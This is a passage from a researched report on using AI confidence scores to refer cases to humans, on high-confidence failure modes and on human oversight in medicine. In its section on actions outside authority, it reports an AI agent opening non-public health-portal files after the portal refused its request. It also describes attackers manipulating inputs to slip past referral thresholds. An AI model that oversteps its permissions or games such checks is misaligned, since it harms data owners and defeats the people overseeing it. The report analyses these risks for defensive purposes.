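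Referral may still be a good choice despite the two extra misses. At $20 a review, reviewing 2,000 cases instead of 10,000 saves $160,000, so on cost alone referral is worthwhile unless each missed illness costs more than $80,000. The staff might also read 2,000 cases more carefully than they would read 10,000. If they missed six of the 80 ill people instead of eight, total misses would be back to ten.

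### The German mammography test

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, ran an early test of referral on old mammograms from Germany's national programme. Their AI scores each examination from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks. The system treats an examination as normal if its score is below a lower threshold, and as suspicious if it is above an upper threshold, whatever the radiologist decided. The radiologist's original decision stands for scores in between.

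The group chose the thresholds on one set of examinations and tested them on about 83,000 others from two screening sites that were new to the system. The table shows three of the settings they tried.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly cleared by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
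| Referral, set to clear more | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was worse than a radiologist when it decided every case alone, but the two together were better than either, because the AI did very well on examinations with extreme scores. The extra cancers must all have come from the upper threshold, since automatic clearing can only miss cancers that the radiologist would have found. A hospital that adopted only automatic clearing, to save time, would therefore not gain sensitivity.

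These results probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. Leibig and colleagues included only cancers that screening had found and left out interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, so the test can't show how the AI would have handled cancers that both radiologists missed. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI result. In practice, they might correct some of the AI's errors or overrule a correct warning. Vara, which makes the system, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

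### Suspicion and certainty

A high suspicion score means the system rates cancer as likely, while high certainty means its answer, whether "cancer" or "normal", is unlikely to be wrong. With a well-calibrated model, certainty is high for examinations with a 1% or 99% chance of cancer, but suspicion is high only at 99%. At 50%, suspicion is moderate and certainty is at its lowest. The Norwegian scenarios sent the most suspicious examinations to radiologists, whereas a system that refers by certainty may decide some of those itself.

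Verboom's group tested using an AI's uncertainty to choose which of 41,469 Dutch mammography examinations to refer to radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The AI produced a suspicion score and an estimate of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty was high, two radiologists read the examination, however low the suspicion score. Otherwise, whether the woman was recalled depended only on the suspicion score. The group set the thresholds for suspicion and uncertainty on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

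| | Share read by radiologists | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Referral by uncertainty | 61.9% | 23.6 | 6.6 |
| Referral by suspicion alone | 91.1% | similar | similar |
| AI alone | 0% | 52.8 | similar |

Using suspicion and the uncertainty estimate together cut the radiologists' reading by 38%, while suspicion alone cut it by 9%. That 9% is hard to compare with the Norwegian result, in which suspicion alone could clear half the examinations, because the Dutch group used a different model and looked for a split that kept detection about level. Clearing half the Norwegian examinations would have missed 2% of the detected cancers.

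The best of the eight uncertainty measures the group tried was also one of the simplest: the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region of the image, which is highest when that probability is 50%. This measure and Leibig's two thresholds all treat an answer as certain when a probability-like score is near either end of its scale, so they can't detect when a model is confidently wrong. Among the women in the Dutch test whose cancer was found at screening, the system confidently cleared one, a 52-year-old with an early, non-invasive tumour. One of the two radiologists had also judged her mammogram normal.

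When the AI was certain, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. The difference was not statistically significant, but those examinations included only about 77 cancers, so the gap was about three women and the test could not have detected a modest disadvantage. All the mammograms came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, and the most recent dated from 2018. The study didn't measure reading time, but radiologists would probably save less than 38% of it, because the examinations left for them are the harder ones.

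The AI alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions. RSNA reports that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and Verboom suggests that radiologists could also review the mammograms of women the AI would recall. This would add little work, since few women are recalled, and would remove some false alarms, but it would not help women the system wrongly clears.

A Spanish programme went further and left radiologists to read only about a third of examinations. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the programme found 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women.

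### Who gets referred

In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. That may be sensible, since cancer is harder to see in dense tissue, but it shows that a single threshold can affect groups differently. The danger is greater for groups in which the model's errors are not marked as uncertain.

In 2020, Jones and colleagues tested models on five collections of images and text. Referring more cases to a human raised a model's average accuracy on the cases it kept, but for the group with the worst results, accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to fail on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

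The reason is easiest to see in a task with two possible answers, where the model is right about half the time when it is least confident. Suppose it is right on 45 of 100 patients, and the operator refers the 40 least confident cases, of which 20 are right and 20 wrong. The model is right on 25 of the remaining 60, so its accuracy falls from 45% to 42%. If it had started at 70%, referring 40 cases with the same split would have raised its accuracy to 83%.

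Jones and colleagues saw accuracy fall in this way when a model predicted hair colour from photographs and had learned to use gender as a clue. Referral can also widen the gap between groups even when it improves accuracy for all of them. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, referring half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. Training the model to do as well as possible on its worst group removed most of the problem, and referral then helped every group. That method requires developers to know which group each training case belongs to, and they often lack this information.

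Later work suggests that the effect depends heavily on the task and the score. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a set of benchmark tests, found that referral reliably reduced errors, but its effect on two standard measures of fairness between groups was unpredictable, much like the effect of referring cases at random. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether pupils will answer questions correctly. With 20% of cases referred overall, the rates for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender were all between 19% and 22%, but the rates by year group rose from 15–18% in the younger groups to 22–29% in the older ones. The study attributes this difference to how hard the predictions were, so it doesn't treat it as unfair.

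*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that a system decides the same share of each group's cases at every confidence threshold only if its confidence scores have the same distribution in every group. Real scores will seldom meet this condition exactly. Equal shares wouldn't guarantee equal accuracy, and a group with more high-confidence errors may need more referrals than others.

Referral can benefit a patient by bringing a more careful reading, but it can burden a loan applicant with a longer wait and a decision that depends on which officer picks up the file. Using hypothetical cases, Sargeant and colleagues argue that a formally neutral threshold could amount to unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010 if people from under-represented groups end up on this slower track more often because the lender has less data about them. They prefer to show the officer every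 prediction and flag the uncertain ones in yellow, although they say it is unclear whether this improves decisions.

An operator can check for unequal effects by counting, for each group, how many cases the system decides alone and how many of those decisions prove wrong. This is difficult when groups are small. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) points out that the best and worst groups in a test will differ even when a model works equally well for all of them, because each group's result comes from a limited number of patients. A small sample can also hide a high error rate. If the system has decided 60 cases from a group and none has proved wrong, its true error rate for that group could still be about 5%, or 25 times the 0.2% threshold.

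## Errors made with high confidence

If a system refers only its low-confidence cases to a person, confident errors get through, such as the four wrong clearances in the screening example. Current systems still make such errors. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven frontier AI systems on 32 difficult cases from real patients and report that the failing answers were fluent and expressed no uncertainty. This evidence is limited because the project has ties to a company that invites AI developers to test their models on the cases, and 28 of the 32 cases are unpublished.

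A wrong answer can get a high confidence score for several unrelated reasons, and a check that works against one may not work against the others.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A brain-scan model whose softmax output covers only "bleed" and "no bleed" must divide all its confidence between those two answers, even when given an image of a knee. If the image contains a bright patch like those the model has learned to associate with bleeding, "bleed" may get a score of 0.99.

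Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network becomes almost certain about nearly any input that is extreme enough. These networks divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit changes linearly with the input. Multiplying all the numbers in an input by a larger and larger factor eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others keeps widening. Suppose the logit for "bleed" is twice the factor and the logit for "no bleed" equals the factor. The confidence in "bleed" is then 95% at a factor of 3 and 99.995% at a factor of 10.

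Temperature scaling doesn't solve this. With a temperature of 2, the model still reaches 99.995% confidence, but at a factor of 20 instead of 10. A referral threshold doesn't help either, because the model's confidence is far above it.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel brightness is limited, but it is more relevant to laboratory values. A creatinine result (a measure of kidney function) of 1.0 in American units is 88 in the units most other countries use, so confusing the units can put a healthy patient's result far outside the training data. A check that rejects impossible values would catch this error. Developers can also train a network to give low confidence on random noise, as Hein and colleagues did, or add an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the others. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative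 Neural Networks* (2023) proves that an extra class can stop confidence from rising without limit far from the data.

Most unfamiliar cases in a hospital are less extreme, such as a rare disease or a new kind of implant. Most detectors for these cases use either the model's own uncertainty or the distance between the new case and the training cases in the model's internal features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that both approaches have the same basic flaw. A model learns only the features that help it tell its known classes apart, and those may not distinguish a new class from the old ones. In one of the paper's examples, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced features for dogs that overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a distance-based detector did barely better than chance (an AUROC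 of 0.54).

They also tested uncertainty-based detectors with 14 image models, setting each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed. The results were worse for a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. It was right on 96% of familiar examples, but with the same kind of threshold, over 92% of examples from two other collections passed as familiar.

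The usual ways to improve detection of unfamiliar inputs have their own problems. The models in an ensemble disagree less as the training data grow, because the data leave less room for them to differ. In Li and colleagues' test of a related method, more training data made detection worse. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of odd images improved detection in most tests, but it reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in changed conditions. For a hospital, this could mean a model that is better at spotting foreign images but worse at reading scans from a new machine. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for things similar to the examples in it. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers in that class recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which were closer to porcupines, one of its known classes. Larger models with broader training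 do better, but even the largest that Li and colleagues tested could not separate all the familiar images from the unfamiliar ones.

Whether a detector works can depend on a detail as minor as ink colour. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on photographs of skin lesions, some with ink marks of a kind absent from the model's training data. Most detected red ink, which resembles the lesions, better than black, green or purple ink. With one standard detector, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. One would expect the opposite, since red ink looks more like the training images. The marks that detectors missed more often also lowered the model's accuracy, purple ink by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9.

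To check that the model's focus caused this effect, the group added small squares to chest X-rays. Detectors noticed bright squares better than dark ones when the model had learned from normal X-rays, in which the heart looks bright. When the group trained new models on X-rays with artificially darkened hearts, the detectors noticed dark squares better. Randomly varying the colours during training helped some detectors and harmed others. Removing the internal features most affected by colour worked better, but a developer needs sample images with coloured marks to find those features, and so has to suspect colour first.

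Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that no detector can learn to recognise every kind of novelty from familiar cases alone. If the same input could come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar population, no rule can always sort it correctly. Detection can fail even when the two populations never overlap, because a boundary that keeps out one kind of novelty may let in another, and the familiar cases don't show which kind will come. The paper also shows that detection is learnable in some narrower settings, for example when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, and noted that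 detectors work reasonably well in practice.

A hospital should therefore list the changes it expects and test a detector on each. It can check for some changes without a detector, since the file usually records the scanner and the patient's age. Those records don't show ink marks or changes that nobody expected.

### Misleading cues

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, scrambled the pixels of chest X-rays until no doctor could have read them, and trained a model on the scrambled images. If the only useful information had been in the shape of the heart and lungs, the model's AUROC would have been about 0.5, which is chance, but it was 0.63. Scrambling preserves the number of light and dark pixels in an image, which depends on the scanner and its settings. If one scanner handles most of the sickest patients, a model can learn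 to recognise the scanner instead of the disease.

If a diagnostic model has learned to use image brightness as a cue for disease, its confidence score does not reveal the problem. Brightness also correlates with the disease in test images from the same hospital, so the model is accurate on them and may be well calibrated. At another hospital, brightness may be unrelated to the disease, but the model still relies heavily on it.

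Ong Ly and colleagues used the scrambled data to predict how well a model would do elsewhere. They took its normal AUROC, subtracted the AUROC of the model trained on scrambled data and added 0.5, the value for chance. The table shows four of their comparisons. Some estimates differ from the formula by 0.01 because of rounding.

| | Original data | Scrambled data | Estimate for other data | Result on other data |
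|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CT scans for lung scarring | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Across all their datasets, the normal AUROC was on average 0.20 too high and the estimate 0.04 too low. The estimate was much too pessimistic for the heart tracings, probably because a model can use a cue when nothing else is available and still learn better features from intact data. The estimate can also miss cues that have a shape, such as the chest tube that Jones and colleagues describe, because scrambling destroys those too. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, a review, lists others from models meant to detect COVID-19 on X-rays, including the font of a hospital's text labels and whether the patient was lying down.

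Another test is to cover the part of the image that matters. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, covered the lungs in chest X-rays, and every model they had trained on one large Spanish collection still did better than chance. This shows that the rest of the image contains cues the models can use, though it doesn't prove that they ignore the lungs when the lungs are visible.

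General-purpose models can do something similar. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) chose 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66% right with the image and 38% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o got only 3% right without the image because it often declined to answer, which is the better response. For 40 questions, the group then replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, although Gu and colleagues note that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

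When the image was missing, replacing one of the wrong options with "Unknown" made the models 5 to 8 percentage points more accurate. They seem to have ruled out "Unknown" like any other wrong option, even though it was the honest answer.

The best remedy is to change only the suspected cue and see whether the answer changes. *RoentMod*, which presents a tool for editing chest X-rays, lists three main ways to find misleading cues: editing images in this way, testing directly for a suspected cue, and using heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the answer. Editing tests only cues that somebody has thought of, but data from other hospitals can expose others, unless those hospitals have the same habits.

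### Errors that models share

If five models each get 10% of cases wrong and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong in one case in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If they have all learned the same mistake, all five will be wrong in nearly 10% of cases. An operator who assumes the errors are independent and approves every unanimous answer could underestimate the risk almost 10,000-fold.

Models' errors are usually partly shared, and even a little sharing can remove most of the benefit of combining models. Suppose a tenth of cases are hard, and each of five models is wrong on 82% of those and 2% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if the models err independently within each group, all five will be wrong together on 3.7% of cases. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote will be wrong 9.6% of the time, compared with 10% for a single model and 0.9% for five models whose errors are all independent.

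*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An operator who picks the five most accurate models may therefore get less varied errors than one who picks five mediocre models.

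Some agreement on wrong answers is natural, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, but the agreement is no less dangerous for that. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 models chose the same one of nine wrong answers, and on six others, 36 models chose the same wrong answer.

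*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but voting did not always select it. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Shared errors also affect AI systems that check other AI systems. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the other models, and the grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The same could happen with Doctronic's planned AI judge, particularly if it comes from the same company as the model it judges.

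Disagreement between models is still a useful reason to refer a case, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. It is better to check the answer against something outside the models, such as a current drug reference for a dose or a blood test for kidney function. This works only for facts that someone has recorded or can measure. An operator can also test its models on cases with known answers and count how often they are all wrong together. Three hundred cases without a joint error would show only that the rate is probably below 1%, and that limit is still a thousand times the one in 100,000 expected if the models' errors were independent.

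### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

A model's predictions can be accurate, well calibrated and rightly confident, but still lead to bad decisions if the quantity it predicts is a poor guide to the decision. Suppose two patients' kidneys are failing at the same rate. One sees her specialists regularly and will cost her insurer $9,000 next year. The other lives far from a clinic, misses appointments and will cost $3,000. A model could predict both costs exactly, but if the insurer offers a nurse's support only to patients with a predicted cost above $6,000, the second patient won't get it, although he probably needs it more.

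In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used American system that selected patients for extra care by predicting what their care would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Without this disparity, 46.5% of the patients selected for extra help would have been Black, instead of 17.7%. The error came from using cost to measure need, so a better-calibrated model of cost would have made the same mistake.

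Referring uncertain cases wouldn't have helped either, because nothing would have lowered the model's confidence. Nor would it help with a benefits system that applies an unlawful rule exactly.

The remedy is to compare the system's decisions with the outcome that matters, such as how ill the selected and rejected patients are. But need is harder to measure than cost. The number of diagnoses is a better measure of need than the size of the bill, but people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses as well as lower bills. To find out how ill they are, the insurer might have to examine a random sample of them.

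### Guarantees that hold only on average

Conformal prediction can guarantee that its ranges contain the true value for 95% of patients. The guarantee still holds if the ranges are always right for 95% of patients and always wrong for the other 5%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her predictions could be right 95% of the time overall but always wrong for patients under 25.

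With X for what the doctor knows about a patient, Y for the true result and C(X) for the predicted range, the average guarantee is

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 0.95.

Patients would prefer a guarantee that applies to people exactly like them:

P(Y is in C(X), given X = x) ≥ 0.95, for almost every x.

Earlier researchers had shown that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, and Barber and colleagues restate the result. If X includes continuous measurements, any method that meets the second condition for every possible population must give ranges that are infinitely long on average at almost every x. Probably nobody in the data has exactly this patient's age, weight and test results. Without an assumption that similar patients respond similarly, people with exactly these values could respond in a completely different way, so the range has to allow for any response. The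 result doesn't apply to a value that many people share, such as a blood group.

A hospital might settle for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of its patients. It could do this by raising overall coverage to 99.5%. The ranges would then miss for at most 0.5% of all patients, and even if those patients all belonged to one group of 10%, they would be only 5% of that group. But ranges with 99.5% coverage can be too wide to be useful, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better if the guarantee has to hold for every group of that size. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) notes that many recent methods try to improve on the average guarantee within the same basic limits.

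The practical remedy is to choose groups in advance, such as patients under 25, and calibrate each one separately. By the conformal rule given earlier, a group needs at least 19 calibration cases for 95% coverage, because with fewer the method must include every possible answer. Ten yes-or-no characteristics combine into 1,024 groups, which would require at least 19,456 cases even if patients were spread evenly among them. Small groups will often remain unprotected, as will any group not chosen in advance.

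### Deliberate manipulation

Calibration describes how reliable confidence scores are for cases that arrive in the ordinary way. An insurer may accept that 0.1% of false claims score high enough for automatic payment. But if each version of a false claim has an independent 0.1% chance of passing, someone who submits 1,000 different versions has a 63% chance that at least one will pass. A claimant who learns from each refusal would have a better chance.

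People can manipulate the input, for instance by altering a document or image. Hein and colleagues note that very small changes to an input can change a network's answer. An attacker can also manipulate the confidence score. Raising it lets a wrong decision avoid referral, while lowering it on many ordinary cases could overwhelm the reviewers. An attacker who can test how the system responds can use the threshold as a target.

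Developers can train a model on manipulated examples to defend it against attacks. In 2018 Hein and colleagues considered this the only defence that later attacks had not broken, apart from defences with formal guarantees, and those guarantees were good only for small networks. The training mainly protects against the kinds of change it includes. Operators can also limit repeated attempts, compare the input with a record the applicant doesn't control, and audit a random sample of high-scoring cases. Nobody can avoid a random audit by raising the score, but it finds rare fraud slowly.

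### Actions outside an agent's authority

An AI agent can be confident that an action will succeed without being authorised to take it. Suppose an agent is authorised only to renew prescriptions, but is 99.9% sure that a patient needs a potassium test and that the clinic's software would accept the order. It should not order the test, even if it is right about both. Raising the confidence threshold would not prevent it from doing so, and might even favour the test over renewals the agent is less sure about.

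In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching Australian health spending opened non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal after the portal had refused its request, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that the government did not hear about the incident until 10 September.

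An agent that is unsure has reason to ask someone who knows more, but one that lacks authority has reason to ask someone entitled to decide, even if that person knows less than the agent. An operator can enforce limits on the agent's authority with permissions that the model cannot change, such as an account that can only renew listed drugs. The operator can also stop the agent and alert a person whenever a request is refused. Permissions fail if the software enforcing them has a gap or if the operator grants too much. They also don't prevent misuse of a permitted action. For example, an agent allowed to send e-mail can send the wrong person's records.

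The table shows how the score tends to behave in each type of failure, and which other check could catch it.

| Type of failure | Does the confidence score tend to rise? | Other check |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | It often stays high, and can approach 100% for extreme inputs | Limits on possible values, scanner and patient records, detectors tested on expected changes |
| Misleading cue | Yes, when the cue is present | Images with the cue added or removed, data from other hospitals |
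| Shared error | Yes, if the score depends on agreement between models | A source outside the models, counts of joint errors |
| Wrong target | Not necessarily, but it can be high and accurate for the wrong quantity | Comparison of decisions with real need or harm |
| Guarantee that holds only on average | Not necessarily, but the overall figure hides the failing group | Coverage measured separately for each group |
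| Deliberate manipulation | Yes, if the attacker aims to avoid referral | Independent records, limits on repeated attempts, random audits |
| Action outside authority | It is unrelated to permission | Permissions enforced outside the model, approval by an authorised person |

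## What human reviewers catch and miss

Having a person review doubtful cases, or audit random ones, reduces harm only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. People often follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This tendency, known as automation bias, predates current AI. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of software that reads heart tracings. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases ended in unnecessary drug treatment.

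Reviewers do catch some errors, and how many they catch depends heavily on the conditions they work under.

### What a reviewer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a framework in which human oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. A person can achieve this by taking over when the system fails, by spotting and correcting its errors, or, hardest of all, by working with it so that the two together do better than either alone. Whoever monitors the system must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they also need the authority and skill to act, and action must still be possible.

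In the prescription example, the physician who receives a referred renewal needs information that the AI didn't have, such as a recent blood test. She needs the skill to interpret it, a few minutes to do so, and the authority to refuse the renewal. She also needs a reason to look closely at this request, even though the last fifty were fine. If each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

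### Information that doesn't come from the system

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians then saw the answer and cited sources from an AI system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA.

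The counts in the preprint also make it possible to work out how the physicians did as a check on CORA.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 644 | 92 | 736 |
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Physician right in the end | 577 | 31 | 608 |

CORA alone would have been right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians did better with it than without it but worse than if they had copied its answers. They reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, about a third, and a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. This was a hard test of the physicians, because they saw only the written question CORA saw and could not examine a patient as they would in a clinic.

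When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians were much more likely to give up their correct answer if they thought a cited source supported CORA (15 of 23 cases) than if they didn't (2 of 25). These samples are small, and the influence may run both ways, because physicians who already find an answer convincing may judge its sources more favorably. CORA also chose the citations itself, so they were less independent than they looked. Relying on them was still reasonable on the whole, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where a majority of physicians found a supporting source and on 66% of the others.

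Reviewers can also be misled when an AI gives no warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI. The study was small and used a test set with unusually many AI errors. But if the effect is real, a system that flags only its doubtful cases may make reviewers less careful with the rest.

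### Competence and wrong advice

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the scores came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms the radiologists scored correctly.

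| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got most of these mammograms wrong. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it can't show how often this happens in practice, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real products and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. The problem may also have little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

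Training doctors to evaluate AI output doesn't seem to be enough to make them reliably catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered evaluating its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored an average of 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, the doctors' scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower.

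There was no group of untrained doctors, so the trial doesn't show that the course was useless. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

Other studies find much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help, and accuracy got worse in only 32 of them (0.6%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 assessments, so the pathologists had few chances to be misled. They did worse by adopting the AI's error in 12 assessments, which is 0.2% of the total but 10% of those where the AI was wrong. The 10% figure is more useful to an operator who wants to know what a reviewer will catch. It is still far better than the radiologists' results, perhaps because the pathologists could check the AI's advice against the slide.

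A field trial also found no sign that doctors simply copied a chatbot's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who hadn't, and a classifier could hardly distinguish them. This is somewhat reassuring about routine use, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

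### When a pair beats the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI systems did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI system, by 0.23 standard deviations. Oversight would have an obvious benefit if the pairs had done better than either alone.

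Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than it at the task, but adding a person tended to hurt when the AI was better, presumably because people couldn't tell which of its answers to overrule. The losses from pairing people with AI came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, the kind that referral systems pass to people.

More recent medical trials mostly fit this pattern. Sánchez reviews a trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials. In one, physicians managed patients' care better with GPT-4 but took longer, and they didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the other, published in 2026, AI help improved diagnosis whether the AI gave the first opinion or the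 second, but physicians and AI together didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

These averages are a fair argument against having people review every answer from a system that is usually better than they are. They are a weaker argument against oversight in general, because most of the studies count all errors equally. A reviewer who wrongly delays five harmless renewals but stops one fatal overdose lowers the combined accuracy of person and system, yet does more good than harm. The averages also mix cases where the person had extra information with cases where they had none, in which referral would seldom have been worthwhile.

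### Rare errors and fading skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the reviewer's problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to handle whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate. These situations are the hardest and arrive without warning. The operator therefore needs more skill than before but gets less practice, because the machine does the routine work that builds and maintains that skill. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions better or faster than the operator can, the operator can't check each one as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

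Watching for rare failures is difficult. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If an AI system is wrong in one case in 1,000 and a reviewer checks 50 cases a day, she will see an error about once every four working weeks. After three weeks without one, she has learned from experience that looking closely is a waste of time, and a more accurate system makes this worse because errors are even further apart.

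The clearest evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems highlight possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, but only examinations done without it. According to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the 19 doctors had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies, and the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

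A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure similar but not identical to the Polish one.

| | Before AI | With AI | Afterwards, without AI |
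|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

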